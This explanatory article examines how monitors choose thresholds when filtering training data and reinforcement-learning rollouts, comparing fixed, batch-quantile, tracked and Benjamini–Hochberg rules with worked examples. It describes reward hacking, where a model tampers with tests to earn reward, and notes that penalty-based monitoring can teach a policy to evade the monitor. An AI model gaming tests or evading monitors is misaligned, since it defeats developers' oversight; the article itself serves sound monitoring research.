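# Relative and Absolute Thresholds in Monitors That Filter Training Data and Rollouts

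## Monitors, scores and where the threshold sits

Developers often filter what a model learns from. A corpus of web text contains spam and dangerous instructions, and a model training on coding problems sometimes earns its reward by tampering with the tests. There is far too much text and model output for people to read, so developers run a monitor over it. The monitor may be a trained classifier, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), a second language model acting as judge, or a plain statistic. It scores each item by how suspect the item looks. Somebody then has to choose a threshold above which items are flagged.

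An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 0.8. A relative threshold depends on the other scores, as in a rule that drops the highest-scoring 5% of every batch. The choice matters mainly because the distribution of scores rarely stays the same during training. As the model changes, its outputs and their scores change too.

### The filtering loop

An online filter runs during training, one batch at a time. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used such a filter in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* to study reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. At each step, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, for a batch of 256. A monitor scored the answers, and a threshold on the scores determined which ones to flag. In one version of the experiment, the optimizer updated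 the model only on the unflagged answers, and the updated model then wrote the next batch. The coding runs repeated this process 400 times.

The batch at step 300 therefore comes from a different model than the batch at step 1, and the filter influenced how that model was trained. Self-training, a much older technique, has the same feedback loop. A classifier labels unlabelled data, keeps the labels it is most confident about, retrains on them and repeats the process. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) say in *Self-Training* that the best threshold might be different at every iteration.

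### Three designs

The monitor gives each item $x$ a score $s(x)$, and a higher score means the item is more suspect. The threshold at step $t$ is $\tau_t$, and the monitor flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau_t$. The target rate $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.05.

A **fixed threshold** is a number that the developer chooses before training and then leaves alone:

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

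A **batch-quantile threshold** starts afresh with each batch $B_t$:

$$\tau_t = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in B_t\}\big).$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile that a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule flags the top 5% of the batch, however high or low the scores are.

A **tracked threshold** carries over from step to step, with a small correction each time:

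$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(f_t - \alpha),$$

where $f_t$ is the flagged share at step $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If the monitor has just flagged too much, the threshold rises; if too little, it falls. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches error guarantees to predictions. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, derive it for items that arrive singly, so that $f_t$ is either 1 or 0. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a flag then raises the threshold by $0.95\eta$ and a pass lowers it by $0.05\eta$, and the two movements cancel when the monitor flags one item in twenty. A large $\eta$ makes the threshold jumpy, while a small one makes it slow to follow a change. It also never quite comes to rest. As Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out,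 a constant step size keeps it moving after every observation even on perfectly stable data.

Some methods fall between a batch quantile and a tracked threshold. *PercentMatch* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses percentile cutoffs to choose which machine-made labels to trust, because the distribution of confidence scores shifts as a classifier trains. Scoring the whole dataset at every step would take too much compute, so the method keeps a running histogram and blends each new batch into it. The cutoff therefore depends on earlier batches as well as the current one.

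The line between absolute and relative is blurrier than the formulas suggest, because a fixed threshold often begins life as a quantile. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out the usual recipe for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training:

$$\tau_0 = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $C$ is a calibration set of harmless prompts. Such a threshold is relative in origin and absolute in use. It encodes where the top 5% of harmless scores began on one dataset, once. Wong and colleagues calibrated a probe this way on data unrelated to their coding task and got a cutoff of 0.48. On coding answers, the same 0.48 flagged 9.6% of the good ones.

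The phrase "a 5% threshold" can mean two different things. When the calibration set contains only good items, 5% is the target share of good items that the monitor flags by mistake. A batch-quantile rule instead removes 5% of all items, good and bad together, even when the batch contains no bad ones.

### Counting the errors

An invented example fixes the vocabulary. A monitor with some threshold reads 1,000 items, of which 20 are bad.

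| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good items | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All items | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The **base rate**, the fraction of items that are truly bad, is 20/1,000, or 2%.
- **Recall**, also known as the true-positive rate, is the fraction of bad items that the monitor flags: 16/20, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the fraction of good items that it flags: 49/980, or 5%.
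- The **flagged share** is 65/1,000, or 6.5%.
- **Precision**, the fraction of flagged items that are truly bad, is 16/65, or about 25%.

So three quarters of what this filter discards is good, even though it catches most of the bad items and wrongly flags only one good item in twenty. This is because the base rate is low. If half the items were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 94%. When bad items are rare, the burden a filter imposes depends largely on its false-positive rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing filters, describes a case in which a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. In training, false positives remove or distort learning signal.

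Every figure in the list except the base rate depends on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a random bad item and $S^-$ that of a random good one. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that puts every bad item above every good item gets 1.

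### Good ranking, misplaced threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold it uses. Wong and colleagues' coding probe had an AUROC of 0.84. With the threshold at 0.85, it caught 13% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the good answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.48, without changing the probe or its ranking, raised those figures to 51% and 9.6%, and lowering it to 0.29 raised them to 88% and 39.7%.

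Adding 0.2 to every score changes no pairwise comparison, so AUROC stays the same, but more good items now score above a fixed threshold. A batch-quantile rule would flag the same items as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar effect when they replaced the language model underneath a frozen probe with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

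Even without drift, scores can also cluster just below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on Llama-2 against one family of jailbreaks and measured an AUROC of 0.942. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 11.4% of the attacks. Loosening the threshold to flag 7.6% of harmless prompts raised recall to 100%, because nearly all the attacks had scored just below the first threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish this operating-point failure from a ranking failure, where the scores are in the wrong order. Another detector in their study had an AUROC of 0.09 on the same attacks with Llama-3, meaning that it nearly always scored an attack below a harmless prompt, which none of the three threshold designs can fix.

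Model updates can also damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes and then either compressed the underlying models or fine-tuned them with LoRA adapters (small add-on weights). Compression lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, and LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%. The fine-tuning result is more worrying for a filter that runs during training, since reinforcement learning also changes the weights.

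Placing a threshold also takes data. Gao calculates that certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold flags at most 5% of good items requires at least 59 independent good examples. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that even the highest calibration score falls below the true cutoff. A threshold that meets this minimum can still have poor recall. One of Gao's probes, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its inputs, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases at its 5% threshold. Part of this gap probably arises because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the threshold applies to the highest score among up to ten attempts at the same task.

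### Rollouts, groups and two ways to use a flag

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model is called the **policy**, a probability distribution over possible outputs. A **rollout** is one complete output or episode sampled from the policy. A test suite, a judge or some other scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and the optimizer makes rollouts with high rewards more likely.

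How much reward counts as good depends on the prompt, so a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula. For a group of rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one.

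A developer can use a monitor's flag in this scheme in two ways. **Screening** drops the flagged rollout from the update. Wong and colleagues' version excludes the rollout from the group's mean and standard deviation, and the rollout contributes nothing to the gradient from rewards. A **penalty** keeps the flagged rollout in the update but lowers its reward. In an invented example, a group contains four attempts at a coding problem, and passing the tests earns a reward of 3. One attempt passes by tampering with the tests, one passes honestly and two fail. The monitor correctly flags the tampering, and the penalty is 3.

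| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, no monitor | Advantage, screening | Advantage, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers with tests | 3 | +1.00 | none | −0.58 |
| Honest solution | 3 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Each failed attempt | 0 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

Screening stops the policy from learning to tamper. The penalty also trains against tampering, but this gives the policy information about what the monitor reacts to, which it can use to learn evasion. The two designs also differ in how monitor errors affect training. If the monitor flags the honest solution and misses the tampering, the figures in the top two rows swap. A penalty then pushes the policy away from a correct answer, whereas screening only removes that answer from training. Under either design, the tampering now gets the largest advantage in the group.

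If a threshold flags every rollout in a group, a constant penalty lowers each reward and the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change and the monitor has no effect. Screening out the whole group leaves no rollouts to learn from. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening, even when it doesn't remove the whole group, leaves fewer rollouts in each group and shrinks the effective batch.

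### What drifts in each setting

Relative and absolute thresholds are alternatives in three settings, and scores drift for different reasons in each. When filtering training data, the documents usually stay the same, but scores shift when the data comes from a new source or when the model in training does the scoring. With rollouts, scores shift as the model learns new behaviour, which is called **policy drift**. If the monitor is a probe that reads the policy's activations, its scores also shift because the same text produces different activations after an update. The filter's past decisions have also shaped the policy it now scores. Anomaly streams, such as server metrics or sensor readings, drift for external reasons. Angelopoulos and colleagues list seasonality, retrained upstream models and changing user behaviour. Flagging a reading does not normally change the next one, so threshold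 rules can be tested on these streams without that feedback, but the results are less representative of training.

The evidence comes from theorems, benchmarks, controlled training experiments and records of real training runs. A theorem can guarantee the long-run share of items flagged for any sequence of bounded scores, but it doesn't show whether those items were the bad ones. Benchmarks with labelled anomalies measure this, but they don't involve training a model. Controlled experiments do, and they can isolate the effect of a single design choice, though usually at small scale and with a known kind of misbehaviour. For example, Wong and colleagues repeated each run with ten random seeds, on one four-billion-parameter model whose reward hacks they could label automatically. Real training runs are larger, but their records seldom include a comparison run or trustworthy labels for what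 the filter removed.

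## How the two kinds of threshold behave on a single batch

With the policy and the monitor held still, comparing a fixed threshold with a batch-quantile threshold is mostly a matter of counting. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the batch is bad and the monitor's recall is $r$. The flagged share $q$ consists of the bad items that the monitor catches and the good items that it flags by mistake:

$$q = pr + (1-p)\,\text{FPR},$$

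where FPR is the false-positive rate. Under a fixed threshold, recall and FPR depend on the monitor and the cutoff, so the flagged share rises and falls with the base rate. Under a batch-quantile threshold, the developer has chosen $q$ in advance, so the error rates have to change instead. Rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{q - pr}{1-p}.$$

A false-positive rate can't be negative, so $pr$ can't exceed $q$, and recall is at most $q/p$. Precision is $pr/q$, and since recall can't exceed 1, precision is at most $p/q$ whenever $p$ is below $q$.

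A relative threshold flags a fixed fraction $q$ of a batch, so it makes errors whenever $q$ differs from the fraction $p$ that is bad, even if the monitor ranks every item perfectly. If the rule flags 5% of a batch and only 1% is bad, at least four in five flagged items are good. If 50% is bad, at least nine in ten bad items get through. Choosing $q$ therefore amounts to guessing $p$, the base rate of bad items.

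Both limits apply to the percentile cutoffs that Huang and colleagues used to label images automatically. In one illustration, the method labels each type of object as present in the 2% of images that score highest for it. About half the images contain a person, so the method can label at most 4% of the images with people. Fewer than 0.2% contain a hair drier, so more than nine in ten hair-drier labels would be wrong. For rare objects, the method therefore replaces the 2% with the object's frequency in a hand-labelled sample. A developer looking for a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't appeared yet has no such sample.

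### One batch at three base rates

Wong and colleagues used batches of 256 rollouts. In a batch of that size, a 5% batch-quantile rule flags 13 rollouts, since 5% of 256 is 12.8. We compare this rule with a hypothetical fixed threshold that flags 5% of good rollouts and 70% of bad ones. The figures for the fixed threshold are averages over many batches, and those for the quantile rule are the best any monitor could achieve.

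| | No bad rollouts | 1% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rollouts in the batch | 0 | 2.6 | 128 |
| **Fixed threshold:** flagged | 12.8 | 14.5 | 96 |
| Bad rollouts caught | 0 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| Recall | – | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 0% | 12% | 93% |
| **Batch quantile:** flagged | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bad rollouts caught, at most | 0 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Recall, at most | – | 100% | 10% |
| Precision, at most | 0% | 20% | 100% |

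On the clean batch, the two rules flag the same number of good rollouts. They still differ little at a base rate of 1%. If the quantile rule's recall is also about 70%, about 11 of its 13 flags fall on good rollouts. The rules would differ more with a better monitor. If it ranked every bad rollout above every good one, a well-placed fixed threshold would flag only the two or three bad rollouts, while the quantile rule would still flag 13.

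At a base rate of 50%, the fixed threshold removes 96 rollouts, and 24% of those that remain are bad. The quantile rule removes 13, and at least 47% of the remainder are bad, so it barely changes what the policy learns from. A base rate this high is realistic. Wong and colleagues' model did not hack its coding tests before training, but hacking became a dominant behaviour in the runs with a probe penalty.

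Under a fixed threshold, the flagged share also indicates how common bad rollouts are. In this example it equals $5\% + 0.65p$, so a developer who sees it climb from 5% to 37.5% can infer that about half the rollouts are now bad, provided that the error rates have stayed the same. Under a batch-quantile rule the flagged share is always 5%, so the developer has to watch the threshold instead, which rises as more rollouts get high scores.

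### When a fixed threshold stays silent

It is tempting to say that a relative rule always flags something, while an absolute rule flags items only when something is wrong. The clean batch in the table is a counterexample, since the fixed threshold flags about 13 good rollouts there. A fixed threshold *can* be silent, but whether it usually is depends on its false-positive rate and the batch size. If a clean batch has $m$ independent items, then

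$$\Pr(\text{no flags}) = (1-\text{FPR})^m.$$

For $m = 256$ this gives:

| False-positive rate | Average flags per clean batch | Clean batches with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 | about 2 in a million |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 0.39% (1/256) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% |
| 0.02% | 0.05 | 95% |

A fixed threshold usually flags nothing in a clean batch only if its false-positive rate is well below one over the batch size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a version of this for thresholds computed from a calibration set. If the target false-positive rate is $\alpha$, the chance that $m$ clean items all pass is at least $(1-\alpha)^m$, and it approaches that value as the calibration set grows. With a small calibration set, the chance can be a little higher because all $m$ items share the same cutoff and tend to pass together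 if it happens to be too high.

The same arithmetic affects the common rule of treating any value more than three standard deviations above the mean as a possible outlier. A single normally distributed measurement exceeds that cutoff with probability 0.135%. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, calculate that the largest of 40 clean measurements exceeds it 5.3% of the time, and the largest of 100 does so 12.6% of the time. For 256 measurements, the probability is 29%. Iglewicz and Hoaglin accept loose rules when somebody will investigate the flagged observations, but want formal, conservative ones when the purpose is to discard data. An automatic filter discards data without investigation, so the formal, conservative rules seem right for it.

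Stricter thresholds lower recall. Wong and colleagues' strictest probe threshold caught only 13% of the hacks. Even that threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.8%, so by the formula above it would flag something in seven out of eight clean batches. Calibrating a threshold to a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. With $n$ good examples, the smallest rate that a conformal threshold can target is $1/(n+1)$, so the rate in the last row of the table requires about 5,000 good examples.

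### Neighbours, small samples and ties

A fixed threshold flags a rollout based only on its own score, while a batch-quantile threshold also depends on the other scores in the batch. If the filter flags the top 5% of a batch, and that is 13 rollouts, then a rollout that scores 0.60 is flagged when the 13th-highest score is 0.45 and passes when it is 0.92. Reshuffling a dataset into different batches can therefore change which items the filter removes. When more than 5% of a batch is bad, some bad rollouts must pass, so a policy that misbehaves often is harder to filter than one that misbehaves occasionally.

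Chance variation between batches causes errors even when $q$ matches the long-run base rate. If each rollout has a 5% chance of being bad, a batch of 256 contains 12.8 bad rollouts on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A perfect monitor with a 5% quantile rule would miss three bad rollouts in a batch that had 16, and wrongly flag four good rollouts in a batch that had nine bad ones.

The quantile is also noisy. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a cutoff is chosen on $n$ calibration items, its true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with a relative spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. The noise therefore depends on how many calibration items lie above the cutoff, and in a clean batch of 256, only 13 do. By the same result, the share of all good outputs that would score above the batch's 13th-highest score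 averages 5.1%, but is between about 3% and 7.5% in nine batches out of ten.

A fixed threshold calibrated on 256 items would have the same uncertainty, but its error would persist for the whole run. A batch-quantile rule sets a new threshold at every step, so the errors average out. A larger calibration set would make a fixed threshold more accurate. With 1,600 items, Bates and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a 10% target leads to a true rate above 12%. A 1% target could still lead to a true rate above 1.5%.

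The noise is much worse if the developer takes the quantile within each group of 16 answers to the same prompt. Five percent of 16 is 0.8, so the rule has to flag either nothing or at least one rollout, which is 6.25% of the group. For nine out of ten clean groups, the share of good outputs in general that would score above the group's top score is between 0.3% and 17%. Flagging one rollout per group also spreads the flags evenly over prompts, even when the misbehaviour is concentrated on a few. If a batch contains 13 hacks, all answers to the same prompt, and the ranking is perfect, the batch-wide rule catches all 13, while the group rule catches one and flags 15 good answers to other prompts. The advantage of the group rule is that a prompt whose answers all look slightly suspicious can't use up the whole batch's flags.

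Ties cause a different problem, because a language-model judge that returns whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't rank 256 rollouts finely. Suppose eight rollouts score above 7 and another 20 score exactly 7. Flagging only the scores above 7 removes eight rollouts, or 3% of the batch, and flagging the 7s as well removes 28, or 11%. The developer can reach a target of 13 by picking five of the 7s at random, but this treats rollouts with identical scores differently. Even a relative rule flags nothing if all 256 rollouts score 0 and the rule flags only scores strictly above the quantile. Coarse scores also limit fixed thresholds. One of Wong and colleagues' judges wrongly flagged 11.1% of good coding answers at its strictest available cutoff.

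### Floors, caps and z-scores

A simple way to stop a quantile rule from flagging harmless batches is to add an absolute floor $c$:

$$\tau = \max\big(Q_{1-\alpha}(B),\; c\big).$$

The rule then flags a rollout only if it is in the top 5% of the batch $B$ and scores above $c$. If only 0.1% of good rollouts score above $c$, the rule flags nothing in 77% of clean batches. Even when half the batch is bad, it flags at most 13 rollouts.

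A developer can also start from a fixed threshold and cap the flagged share. The monitor then flags everything above $c$ unless that would exceed the cap, in which case it flags only the highest scores. This is the same formula, with $\alpha$ as the cap, so the two hybrids differ only in their settings. With the 5% fixed threshold from the running example and a cap of 25%, the rule flags about 13 rollouts in a clean batch and 64 when half the rollouts are bad. The cap limits the damage if scores drift upwards, but it also limits recall to 50% in the batch where recall matters most. When a batch hits the cap, the policy may have started misbehaving or the scores of good rollouts may have risen, and somebody has to read some of the rollouts to find out which.

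Replacing the maximum with a minimum makes the rule flag at least 13 rollouts in every batch and about 96 when half are bad. This protects recall, but the rule flags rollouts even in a clean batch.

Z-scores are relative in another way. The z-score of an item is its distance from the batch mean in standard deviations, and a common rule flags anything above 3. The cutoff moves with the batch, but the flagged share isn't fixed, so a clean batch may produce no flags. The weakness is that bad items raise both the mean and the standard deviation. In the simplest case, every good item scores 0 and every bad item scores 1. The mean is then $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and each bad item has a z-score of

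$$z = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This exceeds 3 only if $p$ is below 10%. At a base rate of 50%, the z-score is 1 and the rule flags nothing, even though the monitor has separated good from bad perfectly. For any score distribution, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that at most 10% of a batch can lie three standard deviations above its mean. The z-score rule therefore can't flag more than 10% of a batch, so its recall on the half-bad batch can't exceed 20%.

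The problem is worse in small groups. The website Statistics By Jim gives the largest possible z-score in a sample of $m$ as $(m-1)/\sqrt{m}$, so no item in a sample of ten or fewer can exceed 3. In a group of 16, one extreme rollout can reach the maximum of 3.75. Two equally extreme rollouts in an otherwise uniform group get only 2.56 each, so a threshold of 3 flags neither.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards agency's online handbook, restricts a test based on the largest deviation to data with a single suspected outlier. For several outliers, NIST describes an alternative that removes the most extreme observation, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats up to a chosen number of outliers. Another common fix uses the median and the median distance from it, which extreme values barely affect while they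 are a small minority. This can also fail when the judge's scores are coarse, because if more than half the rollouts score 0, the median distance is zero and the z-score is undefined.

### Benjamini–Hochberg on conformal p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapts the number of flags to the batch in a more principled way. It starts by comparing each rollout with a calibration set of $n$ good items, whose scores are $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The conformal p-value of rollout $x_i$ is

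$$u_i = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S_j \ge s(x_i)\}}{n+1}.$$

A rollout that outscores all but one of 999 calibration items gets a p-value of 2/1,000, or 0.002. Flagging every rollout with a p-value of at most 0.05 would just be a fixed threshold with a 5% target. Benjamini–Hochberg instead chooses the cutoff from the batch. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds

$$\hat{k} = \max\left\{k : u_{(k)} \le \frac{\gamma k}{m}\right\},$$

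where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value and $\gamma$ is a target explained below. It then flags the $\hat{k}$ rollouts with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no $k$ meets the condition. Here is an invented batch of ten with $\gamma = 10\%$, so that the limit at rank $k$ is $0.01k$:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 | yes |
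| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.380 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.550 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the first four rollouts, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. If harmless rollouts with p-values of 0.45 and 0.63 replace the two most suspicious ones, the p-values 0.033 and 0.036 move up to ranks 1 and 2, where the limits are 0.01 and 0.02, and the procedure flags nothing. The decision on a rollout still depends on the rest of the batch, but the effect is the opposite of that under a quantile rule. Other suspicious rollouts make a flag more likely because they are evidence that the batch contains bad items.

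The target $\gamma$ is a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected fraction of flagged items that are good. This fraction counts as zero when the procedure flags nothing. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below $\pi_0\gamma$, where $\pi_0$ is the fraction of good items in the batch. If every item in a batch is good, any flag makes the fraction of flagged items that are good 1, so the FDR equals the probability of flagging anything. With $\gamma = 10\%$, the procedure therefore flags nothing in at least 90% of such batches, on average over calibration sets.

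In the half-bad batch of 256, suppose the monitor still catches 66% of bad rollouts when its false-positive rate is 3.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg then flags about 89 rollouts, nearly as many as the fixed threshold's 96. The bound on the FDR is 5% here, half the target, because half the batch is bad. Storey's correction estimates $\pi_0$ from the larger p-values and loosens the cutoff accordingly. Bates and colleagues show that the corrected procedure also keeps the FDR below $\gamma$ with conformal p-values.

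The procedure is weakest when bad rollouts are rare. To flag a single rollout among 256, it needs a p-value no higher than 0.1/256, or about 0.0004, which requires at least 2,559 calibration items. With 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure can flag rollouts only if it flags at least three together. An FDR guarantee doesn't rule out this failure. Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications*, point out that a detector can trivially meet an FDR target by never flagging anything, so they also measure the share of true anomalies it catches.

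The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but the adjustment reduces power. With 1,000 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. In a batch of 256 with a 10% target, the procedure would then flag either no rollouts or at least 12.

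A developer might also test whether a batch contains anything bad, and apply a quantile rule only if the result is positive. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, adds up $-2\log u_i$ over the batch, where $u_i$ is the p-value of item $i$, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. Bates and colleagues show that this test gives too many false alarms when all the p-values share one calibration set. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 20.5%. The correlation between the p-values of any two good items is only $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set, but these correlations add up over the batch. Bates and colleagues also derive a corrected version of the test.

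Benjamini–Hochberg tolerates this correlation because it is positive. A calibration set with unusually low scores makes all the p-values smaller together. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the FDR guarantee under several further assumptions. The developer must have trained the monitor before using the calibration set, and no two scores can be equal. The formula above counts ties towards a higher p-value, which is safe but can make the procedure useless. With the judge that gave its top score to 11.1% of good answers, no p-value would fall much below 0.11, so a procedure with a 10% target would never flag anything. The theorem also requires independent items, and 16 answers to one prompt may not be independent. The good rollouts in the batch must have the same score distribution as the calibration items, and policy drift can break this assumption.

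## What theory proves when scores drift

The calculations so far used a fixed score distribution. The distribution shifts during training, so a threshold that suited the first batch may flag far too many or far too few items by the hundredth. Most theorems about drifting scores bound how many items a monitor flags, but few constrain which items it flags.

### Shifting every score by the same amount

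If the scores of good items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a fixed threshold of 1.64 has a false-positive rate of 5%, and a threshold of 2.33 has a rate of 1%. The table shows what happens when every score shifts by the same amount while the thresholds stay fixed. The recall column assumes that bad items score two standard deviations higher than good ones on average.

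| Change in all scores | False-positive rate, threshold 1.64 | False-positive rate, threshold 2.33 | Recall, threshold 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 64% |
| Up by 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% | 80% |
| Up by 1 | 26% | 9.2% | 91% |
| Down by 1 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 26% |

A one-standard-deviation rise in scores multiplies the 5% rate by five and the 1% rate by nine, so strict thresholds are proportionally more sensitive to drift. In this model, Shire and Kim's worst case, a jump from 1.01% to 15.12%, would take a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. A fall in scores is easier to overlook because false positives nearly disappear, which looks like an improvement, even though recall drops from 64% to 26%.

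A batch-quantile threshold adjusts to any of these shifts at once and flags the same items as before. The flagged share stays the same, so it can't be used to detect the shift. The threshold does move, but a move can have several causes. Suppose it rises by half a standard deviation. Every score in a clean batch may have risen by that much, in which case all the flagged items are still good. Or the good scores may not have changed, and 4.3% of the batch may have turned bad, with scores averaging three standard deviations above the good ones. In that case, about 69% of the flagged items are bad. The full histogram of scores would look different in the two cases, so it is worth keeping.

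### Thresholds that follow the scores

A tracked threshold absorbs drift more slowly. To see what it guarantees, take items that arrive one at a time, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the monitor flags item $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. When we add up the updates $\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$ over $T$ items, all the intermediate thresholds cancel:

$$\tau_{T+1} - \tau_1 = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - \alpha).$$

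Dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\tau_{T+1} - \tau_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the threshold stays within a range of width $D$, the flagged share differs from $\alpha$ by at most $D/(\eta T)$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This bound holds wherever the scores come from, even if an adversary picks them or the filter itself has influenced them.

If every score lies between 0 and 1, the threshold stays within a range of width $1+\eta$, because a threshold above 1 flags nothing and then falls, while one below 0 flags everything and then rises. With $\eta = 0.05$, the flagged share over 10,000 items is within about 0.2 percentage points of the target.

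The guarantee is much weaker if the developer updates the threshold once per batch, using the batch's flagged share in place of $e_t$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 400 updates, as in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the bound is 5.25 percentage points, so with a 5% target, the average flagged share could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 tightens the bound to 0.75 points, but a single batch with 25% of its rollouts flagged would move the threshold by 0.1, a tenth of the scale.

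The best-known rule of this kind is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed for prediction intervals in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It adjusts the level of a quantile instead of the threshold itself. For a 10% target error rate, it starts with the 90th percentile of past errors as the width of the next interval. When an outcome falls outside its interval, the method moves to a slightly higher percentile, and when one falls inside, it moves to a slightly lower one. By the same cancellation, the long-run error rate converges to 10%. With their step size of 0.005, the proof guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,100 predictions, or about 72 years of trading days.

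In practice the method did far better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and over two-year windows the error rate stayed about as close to the 10% target as it would have if errors were independent. Their comparison method kept the percentile level fixed but recomputed its value from the latest 1,250 trading days, so it was also a relative threshold, but a slow one. Its error rate strayed far from the target on several stocks, and it failed for Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. A quantile over a long window can lag behind a sudden change almost as badly as a fixed threshold.

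In the stock example, the next day's trading shows whether each prediction was right, so the method counts real errors. A filter's $e_t$ records only that a score exceeded the threshold, so the theorem controls the total flagged share, not the false-positive rate. The limits on a batch quantile therefore apply here too, on average over the run. A run with no bad items and a run in which half the items are bad can both meet a 5% target exactly. Controlling the false-positive rate requires labels. If auditors check a random sample and the threshold is updated using only the items they find to be good, the same sum controls the false-positive rate among audited good items.

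### How much evidence a drift leaves behind

A shift in scores remains partly visible under a tracked threshold, because the monitor flags extra items until the threshold adjusts. Atarmla (2026) derives the exact number of extra flags in *The Price of Self-Calibration*.

Suppose every score rises by $\delta$ and stays there. Compare the tracker with a copy that receives the same random noise without the rise. Relative to the noise, the affected tracker's threshold starts $\delta$ below the copy's. Whenever the noise lands between the two thresholds, the affected tracker raises an alarm and the copy doesn't. This raises the affected tracker's threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ and lowers the copy's by $\eta\alpha$, so the gap shrinks by exactly $\eta$. After about $\delta/\eta$ such events, the gap has closed and the extra alarms stop. Their total number is therefore within one of $\delta/\eta$,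 however long the shift lasts and whatever the noise distribution.

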